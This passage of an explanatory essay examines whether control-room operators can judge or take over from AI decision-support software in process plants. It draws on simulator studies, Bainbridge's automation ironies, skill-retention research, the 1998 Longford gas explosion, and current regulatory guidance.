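*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, which is much closer to a real process plant than the space capsule the students in Berlin ran. The simulator has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant, and a second screen that lists alarms and procedures. The 48 participants were mostly students, many of them taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. Of the participants, 23 worked from the written procedures on the screen, and the other 25 also received recommendations from a decision-support program.

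The program is built around an influence diagram, a network that links measurements, possible faults, actions and consequences. Each link has a probability and each consequence has a cost. To compare actions, the program calculates

expected cost of an action = sum of (probability of each consequence × its cost)

Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling and its collapse would cost $1 million. If the chance of collapse is 2 per cent with the nitrogen supply left on automatic and 0.1 per cent with it adjusted by hand, the expected costs are $20,000 and $1,000, so the program recommends adjusting it by hand. These probabilities are invented, but the program compares expected costs in this way, looking ahead ten minutes in one-minute steps.

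It detects faults by looking for readings that do not belong together. For two readings, the measure is

conflict = log (probability of A × probability of B ÷ probability of A and B together)

Say the nitrogen supply is on automatic 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 4.5 per cent of the time. But the automatic setting normally keeps the flow up, so the model gives the combination a probability of only 0.5 per cent. The first probability is 9 times the second. The logarithm of that ratio is positive, so the program reports a conflict. It then tests possible faults. If the control valve has failed, a low flow on automatic is no longer unlikely, so the conflict disappears and the program names that fault.

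The influence diagram recommends ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, turns the range into a single number, such as 5.6. The software checks this number against the range and, if it falls outside, ignores it and keeps the range.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested participants on three faults. In one, the automatic control of the tank pressure failed. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and participants had to switch to a slow backup. The hardest was a cooling fault that couldn't be repaired from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with it.

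In the pressure fault, participants took control of the nitrogen valve after an average of 107 seconds with recommendations and 276 seconds without. In the supply fault, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. With recommendations, they also did better on the researchers' overall measure, which depended mainly on how quickly the pressure recovered. In the cooling fault, none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

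The researchers also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what state the process is in, why, and where it is heading. They asked participants questions about the process during each run and had them rate their own awareness after it. Participants who had received recommendations scored significantly lower on the questions than the other group, but the two groups' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly.

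The most likely reason is that the recommendations were short. A written procedure takes the operator through finding the fault, acting and monitoring, while the program displayed only the actions needed at that moment. A participant could fix the pressure without working out what was wrong. According to the argument that software can replace operators' understanding, this would not matter, because the pressure recovered.

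Mietkiewicz and colleagues report no trial in which the advice was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that advice can reduce what people know about the process, but not how many of them would have followed a bad recommendation because they knew less. Two members of the team, including Mietkiewicz, worked for Hugin Expert, whose software they used for the influence diagram. This calls for some caution about the gains in speed, but hardly about the loss of awareness, which a vendor would not have wanted to find.

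*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger comparison on the same simulator, with 92 participants in four groups. Two groups differed only in whether they had the decision-support program. The program again made people faster in the two nitrogen faults, partly because it detected a fault early and so acted as an extra alarm. In the pressure fault, people who had it also opened fewer written procedures. It had almost no effect in the cooling fault, which set off a flood of alarms. Both papers analyse 21 people in each of these groups, so some of the participants may well be the same, and the second paper should not count as independent confirmation.

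In the larger comparison, the share of runs that ended in failure did not differ significantly between people with and without the program in any of the three faults. The advice mostly made people faster, although in the supply fault it also led to milder consequences. In the cooling fault, where the program did not help, people with a simpler tool, a screen that filtered out the less important alarms, failed significantly less often than people who saw every alarm. Amazu and colleagues ran dozens of such comparisons, and a few would come out significant by chance, so this result needs repeating. If it holds up, it suggests that in a confusing situation operators may gain more from a clearer view of the plant than from an instruction.

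### Students and professionals

Nearly all of these people were students, and none had worked as a plant operator. Researchers disagree about whether professional operators behave the same way. Laboratory studies have often found that more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning argued from nuclear control-room data that this trade-off does not appear in complex professional settings. Wickens and colleagues replied that the data did not properly test it.

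The two sides disagree about the degree of automation, which is a slightly different question from how often people follow wrong advice. The Berlin results don't clearly support either side. Manzey and colleagues found that students with the most automated aid had some trouble returning to manual control, but were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

There are good reasons to think professionals would do better than the students. They know their own plant, and some will already have caught their aid in a wrong diagnosis. In the 88-student experiment, that experience cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. Manzey and colleagues also cite research in which expert pilots paid more attention than novices to the signs of a failure. But long experience with an aid could also lead operators to stop checking it. The students used the aid for a few hours, whereas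 an operator may use one for years and see a much longer run of correct outputs.

The limited evidence from professionals suggests that expertise does not prevent people from following wrong advice. In a study of airline-style icing emergencies by Sarter and Schroeder, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, some pilots had an aid that identified where ice was forming. They made more correct decisions than pilots without the aid when it was right, but fewer when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do. The professional tutors described earlier also made more mistakes with a wrong suggestion than with none.

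Language models can give advice on faults for which nobody has written a rule, but their diagnoses are not yet as reliable as those of the aid in Berlin. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the best configuration gave a correct diagnosis in 33 of 39 runs, or 85 per cent, under a generous scoring rule. If the operators of such a plant could diagnose as well as the unaided students did, at 91 per cent, following the model every time would be worse than relying on their own diagnoses, even if all mistakes were equally serious.

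Professional operators are also hard to study because an aid's first failure can surprise each of them only once, so each provides a single observation, and plants can spare few operators for experiments. If one professional in five would follow a wrong diagnosis, a study of ten operators would still have an 11 per cent chance of finding nobody who did. With 30 operators, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Companies that already train their crews on simulators could collect such data by occasionally including a wrong recommendation, which would also give the crews experience of a failure.

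## Whether operators can still take over

The third premise of the replacement argument is that whoever detects a wrong output can bring the plant to a safe state. An operator who has to do this must suddenly run a process that software normally runs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people worse at this.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants. She observed that designers who think operators unreliable automate what they can and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Her reasons for doubting that people can do this well form an argument with four premises:

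1. Skills fade when people do not use them.
2. People know the current state of a process because they have been controlling it.
3. Operators have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally.
4. An abnormal process is harder to control than a normal one.

Automation therefore gives the hardest control task to an operator who is out of practice and has only just begun to look closely at the plant.

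To raise a temperature in a distillation column by 5 °C, a practised operator adds the right amount of heat and waits. An unpractised one adds some heat, sees nothing happen for several minutes, adds more and overshoots. Bainbridge points out that the resulting swings make diagnosis harder, because the operator cannot tell whether they come from a fault or from a misjudged adjustment.

The second premise is about what an operator keeps in mind during a shift. According to Bainbridge, this is a set of predictions and decisions rather than a list of readings, and it takes time to build up. She notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from software in a hurry does not have time to do this.

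The third premise follows from how designers divide the work, since a system that handles all ordinary situations leaves only unusual ones to people. The fourth is usually true, but when a pump fails and a spare is available, for example, a single command may fix the problem. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first two premises, which are claims about people that researchers can test.

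Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The operators at Yokkaichi still had such skills in 2022.

### Forgetting how to start a plant

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how quickly people forget a control-room procedure. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a certain flow and waiting for a tank to fill. One version added steps that depended on a temperature, and another added a second sequence to carry out at the same time. At the end of the two-hour training session, the students did four start-ups without the manual.

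In the third week the students had to start the plant again without help. Three-quarters of them had done a refresher of about half an hour in the second week. Some practised four start-ups with the manual, some did a single start-up as a test, and others did exercises away from the simulator, such as putting the steps in order. The table gives the average share of possible mistakes that each group made after training and in the third week.

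| Version of the procedure | No refresher | Exercises only | One test start-up | Four practice start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 11% → 53% | 22% → 42% | 20% → 39% | 20% → 26% |
| Steps that depend on a temperature | 25% → 67% | 17% → 60% | 20% → 60% | 13% → 35% |
| Two sequences at once | 27% → 64% | 20% → 43% | 27% → 48% | 24% → 35% |

Output also fell. In the version with two sequences, the output of students without a refresher fell from about 490 litres of product to 44, while that of students who had practised fell from 435 litres to 294.

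These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best start-up after training with their first attempt in the third week. Some of the difference would probably have appeared even if the students had been tested the next morning. But every group was compared this way, so the exaggeration cannot explain why the students who had practised did so much better than those without a refresher. It is less clear that practice is better than testing, since the practice group did four start-ups and the test group only one.

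The students were also beginners. An operator who has started a plant 50 times will have learned the procedure far more thoroughly, but may then go years without using it. Frank and Kluge caution that their results cover gaps of weeks and may not apply to months or years.

*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two earlier experiments that distinguished knowing a procedure from being able to carry it out. Participants whose refresher was a knowledge test or a mental rehearsal still knew the procedure, but their performance on the simulator declined moderately. Operators could therefore score well on a company's written readiness exam and still struggle at the controls.

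### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Some of the most detailed evidence on professionals comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different systems switched off, including the autopilot, the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) and the navigation computer.

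The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. On the arrival, with both the autopilot and the flight director off, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The pilots flew less accurately when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

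Navigating without the computer caused more trouble. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old radio equipment, so their difficulty was keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating that mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

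The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally have reported the failures. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. But only 11 checked it against the working altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Noticing the fault was much easier than dealing with it, which is a problem for safety plans that assume detection is the harder task.

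The pilots' results support only part of Bainbridge's first premise. She expected physical control skills to deteriorate, but the pilots' had held up fairly well. This is less reassuring for a chemical plant than for an airline, because a control-room operator usually takes over by choosing setpoints and working out what has failed, while the basic loops still move the valves. Most of that work is the kind the pilots found difficult.

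The second premise also has some support. During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because pilots who are weak at navigation may also be more easily distracted.

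The study also tested each pilot only once, so it doesn't show how well they navigated earlier in their careers. All 16 reported considerable training in radio navigation, and none still practised it without the computer, so forgetting is the most likely explanation. The formaldehyde-plant experiment gives more direct evidence for the second premise, because people who received recommendations knew less about the state of the process.

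### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill is a colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

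The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. At the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors might have found fewer growths because they were busier or saw different patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

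The examinations done with the software on are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any software. If doctors had only become worse at working without the software, the rate with it should have been at least as high as before. Either they had become less effective even with the software, or the patients or the workload had changed.

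Even if the software caused the drop, three months is a short time to forget a skill after an average of 27 years in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, which would call for a different remedy than forgetting would. A study by Okumura and colleagues provides contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal.

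### People who never had the skill

Operators may be unable to take over because they have lost a skill or because they never acquired it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports examples of both. Accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they had to work without it. In an experiment by Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant then averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

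The accountants might recover their skill with a refresher, but the engineers had no skill to recover because they had finished the task without learning what it could have taught them. Newly hired operators at an automated plant may be in the same position as the engineers, like the paper-mill crew who had trained only on a computer.

A language model might make up for the missing skill by telling a novice what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, because they were concerned that such models could help people misuse biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants worked independently for eight weeks, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence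 of three tasks.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. A later, unplanned analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. People with the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

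The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much newer ones would help. It is better evidence about instructions in general. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed the sequence, although all of them could look up instructions and had weeks to retry. An operator taking over a plant has more training than these novices and less manual work to do, but may have only minutes and cannot start again after a mistake.

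### Stopping the plant instead

The main reply to Bainbridge is that nobody needs to take over, because a safety-instrumented system can stop the plant. Such a system doesn't depend on anyone's memory or concentration, or on a diagnosis of the fault. Alhazmi's study and *OperAItor* both count a plant stop as a failure, but a stop that leaves the plant in a safe state satisfies the third premise.

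Bainbridge calls automatic shutdown the straightforward solution when stopping is simple and cheap. When a failure develops within seconds, she considers a reliable automatic response essential whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. An operator's understanding would not help with failures this fast, because there is no time to use it.

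Stopping is harder when the process carries on by itself. The reaction described earlier gives off 100 kW of heat at 340 K and about 990 kW at 370 K. Suppose the reactor holds 5,000 kg of liquid with a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K), and a power cut stops both the feed and the cooling. The reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting, and

temperature rise per second = heat released ÷ (mass × heat capacity)

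At 340 K this is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01 K per second. If the reaction uses up little of the reactant, the first 10 K take about 11 minutes. But the reaction speeds up as the liquid gets hotter, so the rise from 360 to 370 K takes only about two and a half minutes.

A trip that only closed the feed valve would therefore leave this reactor heating itself. Engineers can design a better trip that also starts emergency cooling from a separate power supply, without the operator's help. If the emergency cooling also fails, no automatic step remains, and someone has perhaps ten minutes to find another way to remove the heat. Bainbridge gives an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that nobody can simply switch off.

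A trip can postpone the need for a skilled operator by a day, but it doesn't remove it, because a plant that has stopped safely must start again. Startup includes some of a plant's most dangerous hours. It is also often manual, and it is the task that Frank and Kluge's students forgot so quickly.

Automatic shutdown is also limited to conditions that somebody anticipated and an instrument can measure. At Texas City, the level reading fell while the tower overfilled, so a trip set at 100 per cent on that transmitter would not have acted. A trip on a second, independent level instrument higher up might well have prevented the explosion, but someone would have had to realise beforehand that the tower could overfill without the first instrument showing it.

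Automatic control can also delay the response of a trip or an operator. Bainbridge warns that it can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If deposits build up in a cooler, for example, the temperature loop opens the coolant valve a little further each week and the temperature stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb, and the operator takes over a plant with no spare cooling capacity. Language models handled some upsets in Alhazmi's simulations, but only with remedies that engineers had prepared.

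### Keeping people able to take over

Simulator practice is the remedy with the best evidence. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, half an hour of it prevented much of the decline. According to Chemical Processing's *Operator Training*, companies are also using simulators to train new operators as experienced staff retire. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need one that changes over time to learn to recognise gradual faults.

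Drills matter most in plants that rarely have upsets. If a plant with five crews needs a manual takeover once every five years, each crew will face one about every 25 years, and many operators will never see one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. In Casner's study, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for unforeseen faults, and finds it ironic to train them to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

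Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that training and procedures often treat variation in how people work as a defect, even though systems keep running because people adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. They cite the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down. The pilots could not have learned about it by practising the existing procedures. This is a good argument against drills with only one accepted answer, but not a reason to stop practising.

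Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. This would also keep them familiar with the plant's current state, which a simulator cannot do. It may reduce the savings from automatic control only slightly. If a learned controller saves 40 per cent of the steam, and operators run the column manually for half an hour in every eight hours without saving any, the overall saving falls to 37.5 per cent.

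Half an hour may not provide much practice, however. The operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust their valves about every 15 minutes, so they would make only about two adjustments. A full shift by hand once a month would give them about 32, and time to see the effects. If a process is too unstable or too complicated to run safely by hand, operators have to practice on a simulator. Manual operation on a quiet day also does little to prepare people for an upset.

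The kind of manual work operators do also matters. Casner and colleagues doubt that steering by the flight director keeps pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp, because the system has already calculated what to do. An operator who enters setpoints that software recommends is in a similar position. Bainbridge writes more generally that people who follow computer advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves.

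A plant could instead leave some decisions with the operator all the time, but research has not produced a simple rule for dividing the work. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, possibly because the autopilot gave them time to think. The AutoCAMS students with the most automated aid had some trouble returning to manual control, so a sensible division might leave only the fast, repetitive adjustments to software. Operators would regularly predict what the plant will do next, choose a setpoint and check whether they were right.

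## Who has to hold the understanding

An operator who can neither judge the software's output nor take over from it depends on what other people know, perhaps the plant's engineers, the company that sold the software, or a regulator. Such dependence is normal. The philosopher John Hardwig points out that he has no evidence of his own for his beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding.

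Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that beliefs held on someone else's authority can be rational. Someone with good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief also has good reasons to hold it, even if they could not follow the expert's reasons. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. By this standard, an operator can rationally follow an engineer's instruction without understanding it.

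However, Hardwig requires that the chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose an operator trusts a program because the plant's engineer approved it, the engineer approved it because the vendor recommended it, and the vendor recommends it because many plants have approved it. Everyone in this chain relies on someone else, and nobody has tested the program.

A control room needs two further conditions, which Hardwig does not state. First, the operator must be able to reach the person with the knowledge in time. Someone who reads about physics can wait years for an expert's answer, but an operator may have ten minutes. Second, somebody must be responsible for correcting the output when it is wrong and must bear the consequences. This matters because an expert may have a stake in the outcome or be unwilling to admit mistakes, which Hardwig lists among the grounds for refusing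 to trust one. A layperson can only accept or reject a biased expert's arguments, while other experts can test them.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees with Hardwig that experts depend on one another but rejects his claim that the person who trusts them has no evidence. This dispute makes little difference to an operator, who needs a reason to trust the engineer whether or not that reason counts as evidence. Dellsén's argument in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* matters more in practice. Dellsén holds that thinking for oneself is still the right ideal for people who serve as experts. A plant engineer who approves control-room software is serving as an expert, and so should not just pass on the vendor's word.

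### Written, learned and closed models

A model written by hand can meet all three conditions fairly easily. An engineer can open the heating calculation and correct it, and a colleague can do the same if its author has left. The plant owns the calculation and is responsible for it.

There may be nobody who can say why a learned model gave a particular output. This does not automatically break the chain, because Hardwig counts anything that helps establish that a claim is true as evidence, and test results do this. For example, the team that produced the unexplained numbers for benzene had tested its predictions against thousands of measurements.

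The evidence must support the claim that the operator relies on, though. The plant's records supported using the steam formula to forecast, but not to decide when to cut steam. An operator who cut the steam on an engineer's word would be relying on a claim the engineer's evidence didn't support, even if that evidence was excellent for forecasting.

When a vendor's model is closed, the plant also cannot inspect it. Suppose the heating calculation runs in such a model. The vendor knows that the calculation is valid only for water, and the plant's engineer knows that the plant has switched to oil. Neither can tell that 251 kW is wrong without knowing what the other knows.

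Hardwig describes how groups overcome this. His example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team got a given number in it. The group can still know the result because some members know what others have established and what follows from it. The team also met to argue over the analysis before publishing. A plant and its vendor likewise need someone who knows both what the model assumes and what has changed in the plant. A contract can require the vendor to disclose the model's assumptions, but someone at the plant still has to compare them with the plant.

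### Longford, 1998

On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger burst at Esso's Gas Plant 1 in Longford, in Victoria, Australia. The explosions and fire killed two workers and injured eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and cost about $1.3 billion. The plant had air-driven controllers from 1969 and a conventional computer system that recorded readings from about 30 per cent of its instruments, and it used no machine learning.

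The Victorian coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, draw on a Royal Commission's report on the accident. The plant used cold oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas, then heated the oil to separate them and reused it. This hot oil normally kept the heat exchanger at about 100 °C. At about 8:20 a.m. the pumps that circulated it stopped, but cold liquid kept flowing through the exchanger. Within an hour the exchanger had cooled to about −48 °C, and its steel had become brittle.

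A neighbouring exchanger had started to leak, and staff wanted to warm it to stop the leak. Shortly after noon they got a pump running again. Hot oil entered the brittle exchanger and warmed it unevenly, and at about 12:25 a weld cracked. Restarting the pump would seem reasonable to anyone who did not know that cold makes steel brittle.

According to the Commission, neither the operators nor their supervisors knew the dangers of losing the oil flow. They should have closed the outlets that were sending cold liquid to the exchanger. *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999) reports one control-room operator's testimony that in 17 years with Esso nobody had taught him the equipment's critical minimum temperatures.

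Some of the knowledge was on the site. A production coordinator knew that steel could fracture on impact if it got too cold, and in the last minutes he tried to reduce the flow of hot oil. The panel operator misheard his first instruction, and the exchanger burst at about the time of the second. The judge who later sentenced Esso said that the only man who had known the danger was a Navy-trained fitter, who saw the state of the equipment and left just before the explosion. An out-of-date manual, the "Red Book", also had an instruction to shut down part of the plant if the oil flow stopped, but it did not explain the hazard, and nobody used it to run the plant.

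If the staff had followed that instruction promptly, they would probably have prevented the explosion without knowing any metallurgy. This supports the replacement argument, as does the remedy the Commission described, a simple automatic system that could have closed the outlets when the pumps stopped. But once the exchanger was cold, the staff also needed an instruction not to let hot oil back in, and somebody had to know about brittle steel to write it. A model fitted to the plant's records would have been unlikely to supply that instruction, because the records included a loss of oil flow on 28 August that did no harm, as the vessels had not become cold enough to be brittle.

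### Two hours from the plant

Until the early 1990s, engineers worked with the plant and its operators every day. Esso then moved the engineers to Melbourne, about two hours away by road. Its production manager told the Commission that the move was irrelevant to the accident, because a computer system gave the engineers current and past plant data.

The Commission disagreed, concluding that telephone calls and visits did not replace the informal conversations in which operators and engineers had learned from each other. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) likewise notes that the engineers came to understand the plant's operations less well. Despite the data link, the engineering group in Melbourne did not routinely monitor the process, and conditions in one of the plant's absorbers had been abnormal almost constantly since the afternoon of 23 September.

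Phoning managers did not help on the day. Peter Wilson, the most senior person on the site, who later died in the explosion, called the plant manager about the leak. The plant manager told him to ring the production manager in Melbourne, who was out, so Wilson could only leave a message.

An engineer might not have had the answer. Esso's procedures called for a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a plant piece by piece and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell. Esso had studied its two newer gas plants at Longford but never Gas Plant 1, although it budgeted for that study every year from 1995 to 1998. The Commission found it "inconceivable" that the study would have missed everything that contributed to the accident. Engineers knew that cold steel becomes brittle, but apparently nobody had worked out what that meant for this exchanger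 if the oil stopped flowing. Longford therefore failed the first condition as well as the second.

Esso's final submission to the Commission singled out James Ward, the panel operator. *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (Marshall, 1999) describes how Ward's colleagues occupied the plant in protest. The Commission found that Ward had apparently ignored the alarm that warned of the pumps' shutdown, and that the night shift had handed over badly. But false and trivial alarms were so common that operators treated them as a nuisance, and nothing marked this one as critical.

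The Commission put most of the blame on management, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999). The World Socialist Web Site (1999) quotes the Commission's finding that the major cause was Esso's failure to "equip its employees with appropriate knowledge". A court later convicted the company of breaking safety law. Esso was held responsible only after the accident, and a company's liability does not help operators in the control room decide what to do.

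### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is the most complete official advice on AI in industrial control, though it is not binding. Its section on oversight begins, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," which means preventing the equipment from harming people or property. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person can intervene, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

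The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to "lose manual skills". They recommend training people to check outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is invalid. This is good advice, but their claim that human oversight "also maintains human training" is less convincing, because if Bainbridge is right, oversight maintains a skill only when it includes using that skill.

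The agencies also suggest that operators request explanations of the AI's decisions. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that explanations alone will help operators catch mistakes, and the agencies themselves write that "it is an open question" whether the available techniques would be adequate for industrial control.

Their advice on failures is more concrete. Plants should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and add the ways the AI can fail to their safety procedures. Vendors should tell customers when they discover that a product can give improper advice, and operators should be able to switch AI features off. ENEOS Materials had taken similar precautions when it introduced its controller in stages at Yokkaichi.

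Following some of this advice takes considerable expertise. The agencies want owners to know how often a system raises false alarms compared with how often real faults occur. Suppose a program checks a pump every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the pump develops two faults in that time. The program catches both but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of its checks, so it produces about 90 alarms a year, of which two are real. A vendor could honestly advertise this program as 99 per cent accurate, but operators would probably learn to ignore it, as they did the alarms at Longford.

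### European law and the safety standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. One of its high-risk categories covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI at a gas plant like Longford could therefore fall into this category, but a learned controller that saves steam at a rubber factory probably would not. According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the categories listed in the Act, including this one, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

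Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

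Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these protections, because many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. The requirement that people be able to interpret and override an output would give more protection if companies and regulators test whether they can.

Safety-instrumented systems have their own, older rules. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. They grade each safety function by how often it may fail when the plant needs it. At level 1 the limit is one failure in 10 demands, and at level 2 it is one in 100. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets the limit for level 2, engineers would need about 300 successes in a row, because

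0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

The 39 successful runs by the best language model in Alhazmi's study would meet the limit for level 1 only if they had been independent and typical of real upsets, and they would not meet the limit for any higher level.

These standards require competent staff and an independent assessment in addition to a passed test. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI in safety functions in more detail but sets no requirements. In one arrangement it considers, AI controls the equipment while a conventional safety function protects it. ISO and IEC then began work on a follow-up, TS 22440, that was to contain requirements. CISA and ASD's ACSC observed in 2025 that international AI standards were still written largely for office computing.

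### Duties that require someone who can judge the output

A company can fulfil some of these duties with staff who have no idea whether an output is right, but not others.

| Duty | Can someone who cannot judge the output fulfil it? |
|---|---|
| Record inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Accept legal responsibility | Yes |
| Know that people over-rely on automation | Yes, but this alone protects little |
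| Switch the software off at a set threshold | Yes, if someone else has chosen a good threshold |
| Check an output against a second instrument | Yes, if that person knows what it should read |
| Override an output that is wrong but within limits | No |
| State the conditions in which the software fails | No |
| Decide whether a change to the plant makes the model invalid | No |

The operator can therefore do without much of the understanding, but somebody must be able to do what the last three rows describe. A vendor can state many of the conditions in which its model fails, but often won't know that the plant has changed its feed. A regulator can demand a hazard study and check that competent people did it. The Longford Commission recommended requiring hazardous plants to submit safety reports to government, a rule that might have exposed the missing study. But a regulator who visits occasionally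 cannot help an operator during an upset.

The plant's own engineers are the best people to hold the understanding, because they can learn from the vendor what the model assumes and from the operators what has changed. They need evidence that the model's outputs are right in the conditions the plant will operate in, but they don't need to know how every weight in a neural network affects its output. They also need enough contact with the control room to hear about changes, and someone who can answer the phone at night.

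Some processes have no full explanation, so engineers must rely on tests, limits and a safe way to stop. This can be acceptable when stopping is easy and a wrong output only spoils a batch. It is much harder to justify for a reactor that keeps heating itself after a trip.

### The cost of asking for more

Industry has a serious case against stricter demands. A rule that someone must be able to explain every output would exclude refineries' large predictive controllers as well as neural networks. A rule that a person must approve every action could make a plant less safe in an upset that develops faster than people can respond. In Alhazmi's simulations, language models prevented trips that the basic control loops could not. Delaying software that works leaves plants relying on crews and controllers that also make mistakes.

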